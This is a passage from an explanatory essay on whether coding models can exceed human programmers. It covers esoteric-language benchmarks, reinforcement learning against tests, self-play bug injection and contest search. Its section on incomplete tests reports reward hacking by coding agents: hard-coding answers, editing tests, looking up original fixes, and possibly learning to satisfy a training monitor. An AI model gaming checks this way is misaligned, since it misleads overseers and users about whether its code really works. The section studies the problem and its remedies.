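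Another kind of test changes a familiar problem but keeps its appearance, so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes such a test using elementary school puzzles in Chinese, on which leading models of the time lost more than half their performance. The puzzles did not involve code and the models are now old, so the figure is of little use here. But a model could make the same mistake in programming when a customer wants something that looks like a standard feature and differs in one important way.

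### Unfamiliar programming languages

Experimenters can also keep the problem and change the language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence that can be made by deleting items from a list. They asked models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. Four move along a row of memory cells or change a cell by one, and the other four handle loops, input and output. For example, `+++++[>+++<-]` multiplies five by three. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

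The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in any esoteric language was nine problems (11.2%), even with full documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running their programs. All nine were in the easiest group. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts would not start. Adding three solved examples improved scores by only 0.8 points on average.

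Examples may help more when the strange language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, covers four other languages. Sharma and Chopra note that examples in that study raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. That was still far below the usual scores in common languages.

Tools changed the picture almost completely. In March 2026 the website of EsoLang-Bench put the accuracy of coding agents at about twice that of models without tools. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reported much higher scores. They had dropped Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, ran its programs as often as it liked, kept its files from one problem to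 the next, and had three attempts at the hidden tests. These are the scores for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting:

| Language | Documentation only | Documentation and five rounds of feedback | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Other agents did less well. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% over the four languages, and Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%. Kimi K2.5 had nearly matched GPT-5.4 on the familiar Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, scoring 76.8% against 78.2%. The gap between the two models was much larger when they had to work out how something unfamiliar behaved.

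The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by writing Python programs that produced the code, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse working pieces of arithmetic instead of tracking everything by position. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

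Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the technique on to weaker models. Written advice to use a generator did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Giving it working helper code, without any solutions, raised the number to 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet evidently could not write the helper code itself, even when it knew the technique.

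So tools can close the gap for the best agents, at least on short problems, by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. I would call that a fairly impressive case of recombination. But it depended on exact documentation, a program that runs the language, and quick feedback, and a company's private framework may have none of these. Nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data, so the models may also have had some practice with these languages.

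### Do people do any better?

Defenders of coding models reply, correctly, that human programmers also work from known patterns. Engineers learn standard techniques, reuse old code and look things up. It would be odd to hold a model to a standard of originality that most working programmers never have to meet. An experienced Python programmer new to Brainfuck would probably write slow, faulty programs too, though a good one might soon think of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues compared agents only with one another, so their results don't show whether agents or people adapt better.

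The reply is strongest for ordinary software. A booking system for a dentist has much in common with one for a hairdresser, and someone who combines known parts quickly and correctly can build either well. If models do this faster and across more fields than any person, they could surpass human programmers by a wide margin on a large share of the work without inventing anything.

The case for a wide margin is weaker for old private code. An engineer who has maintained a company's payroll system for ten years has learned its names and layout much as the models have learned Django's, but the payroll code is new to the models. The disguised projects give a rough idea of how much this matters. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took more than twice as many actions and read about three and a half times as much text as it did on the originals, yet fixed fewer bugs. Models read quickly, so they may keep their lead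 on speed, but benchmarks built from famous public projects will overstate that lead.

The reply also does little to show that a model could surpass the best programmers by a wide margin, since some of them invented the techniques that others copy. A model can learn those techniques once they are published, but to go well beyond them it needs information that existing human code does not contain, such as the results of running a program nobody has written before.

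## Reinforcement learning against tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies information of that kind, because the model learns from what its own programs do when they run.

### One training step

*One to More, More to One* (2026) divides a software task for this kind of training into five parts: a codebase, the version with the problem, a description of the problem, an environment that can run the code, and a verifier, usually a set of tests. Suppose the codebase contains the `first_digit` function from the earlier sections, and a user complains that it returns −472 for −472. The tests require it to return 4 for both 472 and −472.

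The model makes eight attempts at a fix. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One removes the minus sign before the loop starts, and passes. The other seven fail. The passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way of comparing them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an "advantage":

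Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing attempt gets +2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38. If seven attempts had passed, each would get +0.38 and the single failure would get −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation, the step that Cursor's researchers dropped, gives extra weight to whichever result is rare.

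Training then makes each attempt's tokens more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. The original method also penalises the model for drifting far from the starting model. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so if a successful attempt included reading an irrelevant file, that step becomes more probable too. Training favours useful steps over useless ones only across many tasks, because the useful steps occur more often in passing attempts.

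### Why imitation no longer sets the limit

Unlike the pretraining loss, the formula above does not refer to human code. Even if most published versions of `first_digit` ignore negative numbers, the test on −472 rewards the rare attempts that handle them, and with enough training the model usually handles them. The same would be true of a method no programmer has ever used, as long as the model sometimes produces it and it passes the tests.

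People can also write tests for problems they can't solve well. A slow program that tries every possibility gives correct answers on small inputs, and testers can use those answers to check a fast program they could not have written themselves.

Reinforcement learning has already taken machines past the best human players of Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about expecting the same in programming. There are vastly more possible programs than moves on a Go board, so a model that started from nothing would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, and its habits determine which attempts it makes. An attempt that strays far from those habits is usually nonsense and fails, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

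With pass/fail scoring, a program far better than an expert's earns the same reward as one that barely passes, unless the tests measure the difference, for example by setting a strict time limit.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The last column below gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the weights do not change.

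| p | One attempt | At least one success in fifty | Group of eight is useful for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 92.3% | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | almost 100% | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | almost 100% | 7.7% |

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model ten times better at one attempt but adds less than 8 percentage points at fifty. If the success rate is zero, no attempt earns a reward and the model has nothing to learn from, and in practice a rate of 0.1% is nearly as bad.

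Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have the model make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Yue and colleagues reasoned that if training creates ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts. They found that it solved fewer. On held-out mathematics problems, training raised a 7-billion-weight model's score at one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its score at 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%.

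The pattern was similar on code, where lucky guesses matter less because they rarely pass every test. One of the trained models had practised on 12,000 contest-style problems. For a run of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, the researchers list which ones each version solved in repeated attempts. The original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, gaining one problem and losing four. The original had already been through instruction tuning, so this comparison tests only the last stage of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics, where the untrained model, given 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that had seemed solvable only after training.

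### Are the losses real?

Yue and colleagues relied on curves that cross, with the trained model ahead at one attempt and behind at a few hundred. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) examined whether chance could explain such crossings. Of four trained models used as evidence in the original study, three showed no statistically significant crossing, and the fourth's was barely significant before correction for the number of comparisons. The losses may still be real. Yang calculated that detecting a small loss can take thousands of problems, and these models were tested on 1,000.

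The limit on answer length also matters, because a model that runs out of tokens before finishing gets no credit, and untrained models tend to ramble. On one set of problems, the same pair of models showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000, and a significant one at 32,000. Yang's results on code are just as sensitive to the limit. On 542 short programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, two models trained from the same original beat it at one attempt and were not significantly worse at larger k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both were significantly worse than the original at every k tested.

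With a generous limit and 1,060 new mathematics problems, Yang found real crossings in two models with 1.5 billion weights and none in two with 7 billion. The real losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On problems like the second, the trained model kept repeating a single wrong answer, and it usually failed even when started with a long stretch of correct reasoning. It lost between 2% and 3% of the problems that the original could solve in this way, but training on average improved the model's chances on hard problems.

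The results are more mixed than either side of the dispute had suggested. But Yang also trained four models under controlled conditions and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, and all four fell behind their original at around 200 attempts. A model that learned from worked examples stayed ahead throughout. *LUMOS* (2026) reports a similar result for code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the two kinds of training performed about equally at one attempt, and the model trained on examples pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew.

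### Learning what the model could not do before

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had too little training, or the wrong kind. The best evidence for this on code is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a Flash game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen programs in it. In one family of problems, the program had to accept a robot only if its strip of coloured marks contained a given sequence. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems.

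Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement, as the table above would predict. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed. This helped at first, but after about 100 steps the model stopped improving, and it still almost never passed every test. When they switched back to pass/fail from that point, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

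The new skill carried over unevenly. In a separate set of problems, models had to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving box. After training, the models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of features they had practised separately, but they usually failed when a special starting position required an entirely different approach.

Easier tasks can serve the same purpose as partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had earned no reward on a hard path-finding task learned to solve it once the researchers mixed in easier versions. Sometimes a model needs relevant knowledge before reinforcement learning helps much. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone produced limited and unstable gains when models had to work out what code does, but that the gains were substantial when the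 models first studied worked examples of programs running.

Zero successes in 128 attempts does not prove that p was exactly zero. A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce the right program given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether Sun's model gained an ability or became more reliable at one it barely had therefore depends partly on what counts as an ability. In ordinary usage, we would not say that a programmer can do something they get right once in ten million tries.

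The difference is especially blurred for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, so a modest improvement in each step can make long chains feasible. If a job takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes about one job in 38,000. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of them. Training has taught the model no new step, but it can now do a job that it almost never finished before.

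Newer experiments on agents suggest a different way to reach the same result. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that act over many turns and see the results as they go. On all four benchmarks, two of which involved writing code or database queries, the trained model stayed ahead of the original as k grew. To find out why, the researchers put both models in identical situations partway through programming tasks. The trained model made the better next move in only 46.8% of them. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, this rose to 67.3%, and the trained model went on to finish the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original.

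The training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes time. Its lead shrank when it was allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared. This suggests the training is more useful for long debugging sessions than for work where a single wrong command, such as one that deletes a customer database, can't be undone.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect on questions where the result of one search determined what to search for next. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original model solved 77. The questions were about facts, not code, and a gap of four questions is weak evidence by itself.

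None of these experiments compared the models with programmers, and nearly all used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, while Composer 2 started from a model with about a trillion. The results therefore don't establish a firm ceiling for the largest systems. The losses at large k also matter less to an employer than they do in this debate, because a company that wants a bug fixed cares about the first attempt or the first few. Reliability alone could give a model a wide margin on routine work. The dispute matters mainly for problems that the best programmers can't solve, where a model has to succeed at least once before training can build on that success.

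### When the tests are incomplete

The tests in the `first_digit` example required 4 as the answer for both 472 and −472. A function that always returned 4 would pass both and earn the same reward as the real fix. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is more serious in training than in an exam because each success makes the model more likely to write similar code again.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts available to coding agents, including looking up the programmer's original fix, reading leaked records of later changes, and editing the tests. In some of these cases the final code is good because it is the human solution, but the model has practised finding answers instead of debugging.

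*SpecBench* (2026) attempts to measure the problem in long projects, where agents build a piece of software from a written specification. The agents can see tests that check individual features, and the benchmark measures the gap between their success on those tests and how well the finished system works. Agents almost always passed the visible tests, but many of their systems did not work properly, and the gap was larger for weaker models. Some agents had built features that each worked alone but did not share information, as if an online shop's basket and checkout kept separate lists of what the customer was buying. A few had stored the expected test answers in a table instead of writing a real program.

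A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an honest mistake as well as cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) has a second model examine each solution, along with both sets of tests, and judge whether it cheated. The cheating rate is the number of confirmed cheats divided by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. If a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 pass and 20 of those cheated, its rate is 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 2%, and a model that failed every test would score 0%, the same as one that never cheated.

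Developers' remedies include hiding some tests, removing records of the original fix from the environment, and checking the tasks for faults. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using models to find task descriptions too vague for an agent to know what the tests required, rewriting those that could be saved, and discarding tasks that still had faults. Checking tasks also addresses the opposite error, in which a correct program fails because the tests require something the description doesn't state, as many tests in SWE-bench did.

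Cleaning up the tasks can't remove every shortcut, because some depend on what the agent does once it has started. *The Verification Horizon* therefore supplements checks on the final code with a monitor that watches the agent's actions during training. This seems sensible, but the monitor is also imperfect, and a model trained hard enough against it might learn to satisfy it too. Hidden tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only what somebody thought to test. The more a model's training relies on tests, the more its real skill depends on how well those tests describe what people want.

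### The supply of tasks

Each task needs code that runs and tests that work, which makes tasks much harder to collect than text. Developers mostly build these tasks from GitHub bug reports and the changes that resolved them, as SWE-bench's creators did. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments made this way from thousands of codebases in nine programming languages. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 tasks, some made by planting bugs in working software.

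Other developers generate whole environments for agents that use tools. *EnvSched* (2026) lists some of the resulting collections, which range from 85 environments with 953 tasks to 1,000 environments built around databases. These collections are small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, though a model can attempt the same task many times.

The raw count of tasks overstates the useful supply. Beam's developers kept only tasks that could run in isolation and within fixed computing limits, which favours small, self-contained software over a program that depends on a bank's payment network. *One to More, More to One* also points out that training on many kinds of software task at once can improve performance on some kinds while worsening it on others. The overall score may hide these losses.

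Tasks also become less useful for training as a model improves. At a success rate of 50%, nearly every group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures, so the model can learn from it. At 99%, more than nine groups in ten are all passes and don't change the model. Developers then need more difficult tasks, which are harder to find and to test.

Finding suitable training tasks may be the harder problem in making a model that far surpasses the best programmers. A task taken from GitHub exists because a programmer has already solved it, and the solution to a planted bug is the original code. Practice on such tasks can make a model faster and more reliable than people at work they already know how to do. To go further, the model needs problems that have no known solution but whose answers can be checked reliably, whether people or the model itself creates them.

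## Self-play on real codebases

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, generated its own practice problems. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In chess, it started with random moves and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program already well beyond human level, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

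If software were like chess, a coding model could practise its way past the best programmers in the same manner.

### What AlphaZero had

AlphaZero's neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and how the game would end. A search used those estimates to play out 800 continuations before choosing a move. Each game was scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After the game, training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the game's result more closely, which gave the next search better estimates.

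AlphaZero could look ahead because the exact rules of chess determine what position follows each move. Programming languages also have exact rules, and an agent can run its code to see what happens, though much more slowly. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to explore 800 continuations, while one run of a large project's tests can take a minute or more. And the rules of a language determine only what a program does, which may not be what its users want.

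AlphaZero also got a certain result from every game. A test suite gives an equally definite answer, but only about the cases it covers.

A system that learns a board game through self-play can play as many games as its computers allow, because each new game needs only a board. Self-play is harder to scale in software engineering because each task needs a working codebase. A model can plant many bugs in the same codebase, but the bugs may start to resemble each other.

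AlphaZero always played against the latest version of itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and winning kept requiring better chess. Fixing a bug involves no such opponent, so something else has to keep the tasks at the right difficulty. The tasks also have to teach something useful, which hard tasks don't always do.

### Practice with a Python interpreter

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came close to AlphaZero's conditions by having one language model invent small programming tasks and solve them, using Python to check the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. In the first kind of task, the model predicts the output from the program and input. Given `first_digit` and 472, for example, it should answer 4. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find any input that produces that output. In the third, it writes the program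 from a short description and some examples, and Python tests the program on examples the model has not seen.

The training system uses Python to check each program the model proposes, and rejects any that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts each valid task several times. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the model receives a reward of 1 − s for proposing the task, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. Training started from only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

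Practice on self-made tasks raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks, and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Among the comparison models trained on coding problems from people, the best used 12,000 problems and averaged 61.3% on coding, so the self-made tasks worked about as well as human ones. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models gained more, but this was true only of mathematics. The coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

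The "zero" in the title also doesn't count pretraining. These models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero's network started with random weights.

### Breaking and repairing a codebase

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that self-play should take place in real software. A person who only used a Python interpreter, they reason, could learn every detail of the language but not what real codebases contain. The researchers, most of them at Meta, call their system a first step toward superintelligent software agents. They started from a version of Code World Model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

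For each codebase, the model gets the source code in an isolated environment with the necessary packages installed. It gets no bug reports and has to work out how to run the project's tests. The same model plays two roles, an injector that breaks the program and a solver that repairs it.

Suppose the codebase contains a version of `first_digit` that first removes any minus sign, with tests on 472 and −472. The injector deletes the line that removes the sign, then deletes the test on −472. The remaining test still passes, so the bug is hidden, as many real bugs are. The solver gets the damaged code and the deleted test, and is told to make the code pass it.

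The injector submits each bug as a set of five files, called a bug artifact. One file contains the changes that break the code, and another contains the changes that weaken the tests. A script runs the tests, and a small program turns the output into a list of passes and failures. The last file lists the tests that define the correct behaviour. The system restores those tests before scoring a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there.

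Automatic checks then confirm that the artifact works. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, some must fail on the broken code, and some of those failures must disappear once the injector's changes weaken the tests. The bug must involve a minimum number of files, and every changed file must contribute to it. To check each file's contribution, the system restores that file alone and rejects the bug unless at least one failing test then passes.

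This last check discards any bug in which every failing test depends on two broken files at once, because restoring either file alone fixes none of the tests. Yet faults spread over several files were common among the real bugs that models failed to fix in *BenchChecker*.

Failed repairs provide a second source of tasks, called higher-order bugs. A solver might try to fix `first_digit` by reversing the sign of every input. The function would then return 4 for −472, but −472 for 472. The system keeps this faulty repair in the code and gives the result to the solver to fix. Such bugs resemble programmers' accidental mistakes more closely than a missing block of code does. The researchers used only one such layer because further layers were more likely to repeat existing bugs.

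### The reward for a good bug

The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of attempts that repair the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

With eight attempts at each bug, the rewards are as follows.

| Successful repairs | s | Injector's reward | Solver's average reward |
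|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |

The injector seems to do best with bugs that the solver repairs one time in eight. But it can only influence how hard a bug is, and the number of successes also depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The injector's average reward for a valid bug is then

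R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.125, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time, and the average reward is only 0.16. The average peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26, though Wei and colleagues give a rougher figure of around 0.2 for the best p. The average changes little near this peak, at 0.34 for p = 0.2 and 0.36 for p = 0.3, so moderately hard bugs earn nearly the same average reward.

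### Results

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more problems solved) and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro (about 57 more). Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same codebases with the usual human bug reports and ready-made tests. The self-play model scored higher than that model on both benchmarks throughout training. Its lead is impressive because the benchmarks describe bugs in English, while the self-play solver had practised only on bugs specified by tests.

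The gains are well above the usual noise, which the researchers put at about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks contain the faulty tests described earlier, though that should affect the two methods similarly. The model made one attempt at each problem, so the scores can't show whether it learned to fix new kinds of bug or became more reliable on bugs it could already sometimes fix.

Wei and colleagues then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Training the model only to inject bugs made it worse at fixing them. Training it only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play helped less than training it to do both. The injector's instructions also mattered. When they simply asked for a bug, the injector mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, which taught the solver little. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and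 mixing these with instructions to undo past changes from the project's history worked best.

The solve rate mattered very little, since an injector that earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one produced almost equally good training. Wei and colleagues suspect that the injector can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number, which fits the flat curve above. The injector still changed during training because it shares its weights with the solver, and this may explain why fresh bugs were more useful than saved ones. But there is little sign that it learned to find the solver's weaknesses. Having people choose good instructions for the injector seems to have mattered more.

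### When a better opponent stops helping

Wei and colleagues show that a clever enough injector could earn the highest possible average reward in their game while teaching the solver nothing. This differs from chess, where a stronger opponent keeps providing useful practice.

The agent that sets the solver's tasks could add code that makes the program fail at random about three-quarters of the time, then scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find the addition. The solver would then succeed about a quarter of the time whatever it did. Banning random behaviour would not prevent this, because the added code could use the exact text of the solver's repair to calculate whether to fail, in a way that looks random.

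An injector could also get stuck on a single kind of task. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the injector can keep the difficulty ideal by adding digits as the solver improves, but the solver then practises nothing else. This could happen in Absolute Zero as well.

The researchers therefore recommend limiting self-play by keeping the injector close to its original instructions and basing its bugs on a wide variety of real code. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's English without continued exposure to human language, since two copies of a model could develop a style that they understand perfectly but no customer would use. Their own model's bug reports often were incoherent, copied the tests, or followed the same pattern.

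This differs greatly from AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues could leave to play against itself for as long as it kept improving. Wei and colleagues also could not extend their training because it became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish.

### Adding a teacher

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked at how much of this practice is wasted. A model with 30 billion weights made groups of four attempts at planted bugs. In 47 of 63 groups every attempt failed, and in three every attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures within each group, so 79% of the groups taught the model nothing.

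The system adds a teacher, a second model that does not change during training. When the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's solutions and tries again. If the student now succeeds on only some attempts and still does worse than the teacher, the system uses the bug for reinforcement learning. The injector earns a reward when its bug is suitable for either kind of training.

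The researchers started from 101 real bugs and tested the student on SWE-Bench Pro and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. These are the scores after the last round of the main experiment:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Student after self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Student after self-play with the teacher's solutions added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
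| Student after SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

The self-play in the second row is Liang and colleagues' own version of Wei and colleagues' method. It gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 7.8 in the original experiment, but the student was a different model and had far less training. The version with a teacher used about 100 million tokens over all its rounds, while Wei and colleagues trained on roughly 2.5 billion. Given these differences, the smaller gain isn't a failed replication, but it doesn't independently support the larger one either.

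Training also made the injector's bugs easier. The share that the student fixed on all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, presumably because the reward favoured bugs the teacher could solve.

A model may be able to learn from a teacher that is no stronger than itself. This matters for surpassing the best programmers, because the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Liang and colleagues tried a smaller teacher that solved slightly fewer SWE-Bench Pro problems than the student. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the student went from solving 195 to solving 208, including 25 that neither model had originally solved. A much stronger teacher, which scored 51.2%, produced a slightly worse student than the usual teacher did. Two models of similar ability could perhaps teach each other if they were good at different things.

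The 25 new solutions are less impressive than they sound, because a model often fails a problem on one attempt and solves it on the next. With the usual teacher, the student solved 65 new problems after the first round of training but failed 44 that it had solved before. Chance probably accounts for much of both changes.

Starting with 1,000 real bugs instead of 101 raised the student's best score only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.3%. The best models score far higher on the same public problems.

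### The claim of superintelligence

Wei and colleagues hope that self-play will eventually produce systems that exceed humans at understanding and creating software. There is a good argument for the hope about understanding. Breaking a program is much easier than repairing it, and the injector does not have to know how to repair its own bug, because the original code guarantees that a solution exists. The tasks could therefore become harder than anything a person could manage while remaining easy to check. If a model could rebuild a dozen missing, interdependent parts of a large program in an hour, and the best engineers needed months, it would surpass human programmers by a wide margin at that kind of work, even though people had already written the finished program.

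The argument is much weaker for creating software. AlphaZero discovered the common chess openings without seeing a human game, but Self-play SWE-RL depends on people for both the codebases and the tests that define a correct repair. Even the most useful bugs came partly from undoing improvements that programmers had made. A perfect solver would only restore each program to roughly the state its programmers left it in.

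The solver also sees every test its repair must pass, while an engineer may start with only a customer's complaint. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unit tests cover only part of software engineering, and that real projects can involve months of work and thousands of interdependent decisions.

Self-play might still be valuable for old private code, such as the payroll system mentioned earlier. A company could have a model break and repair a copy of it every night until the model could work with the code as well as the engineers did. In the closest experiment so far, Wei and colleagues trained a model only on earlier versions of 23 codebases that appear in the two benchmarks, but it did no better than one trained on a larger number of other codebases. They suspect that 23 codebases did not offer enough variety.

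None of these experiments compared a model with human programmers. A better test than either benchmark would use confirmed bugs that a project's own maintainers had tried and failed to fix. If a model trained by self-play could fix many of those, it would be the first real evidence that such training can help a model surpass the people whose code it practised on.

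## Search at answer time in programming contests

AI systems for programming contests use search as well as training. After receiving a problem, they write many programs, run them and keep the best. AI's clearest wins over top programmers have come from systems that search this way.

### How the search works

A contest system reads the problem and writes several candidate programs. A test harness runs each program on test inputs and records whether its answers were right, how long it took or what score it earned. The model gets these results and writes new versions. After some rounds of this, the system submits a program, and the judge's verdict gives it more feedback.

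How well search at answer time works depends on what the system can check for itself. In an algorithm contest, every input has an exact right answer, and the program must pass all the hidden tests within a time limit. In a heuristic contest, there are too many possible solutions for anyone to find the best one, so the judge scores each program and ranks the contestants by score. Planning a delivery firm's van routes is a typical heuristic problem.

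Contestants in an algorithm contest cannot see the hidden tests, so they often compare their program's answers on small inputs with those of a slow program that tries every possibility.

网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a small test in which this step mattered. Journalists gave three models a problem from a contest held five days earlier on the website Codeforces. Two players hold pieces of various sizes. On each turn a player may use a piece to ram an opposing one, which removes the smaller piece, or both if they are equal. The program must determine who wins. With many pieces there are too many lines of play to try, so contestants have to find a rule that gives the result directly. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half, and both programs agreed with an exhaustive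 one on 10,000 small cases. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program. It had guessed a rule and written a command to check it by brute force, but the journalists had switched off its tools for that run.

The headline compares GPT's 12 minutes with the 109 minutes the contest's winner took. That exaggerates the lead, because the winner had seven problems to solve and finished an easier version of this one only at minute 70. He then spent about 40 minutes on the hard version, though his work on the easier one probably helped. GPT was still roughly three times as fast as the only one of 519 contestants who solved the hard version, which is impressive. However, the journalists judged the programs on their own computers rather than submitting them to Codeforces.

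In heuristic contests, a system can usually calculate its own score on practice inputs and so rank the programs it writes. But writing more programs brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 programs will score about 115, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 132. If the model instead uses the results of its first 100 programs to raise its average to 120, the best of the next 10 will score about 135. Revision can therefore raise the best score more than writing hundreds of new programs from scratch.

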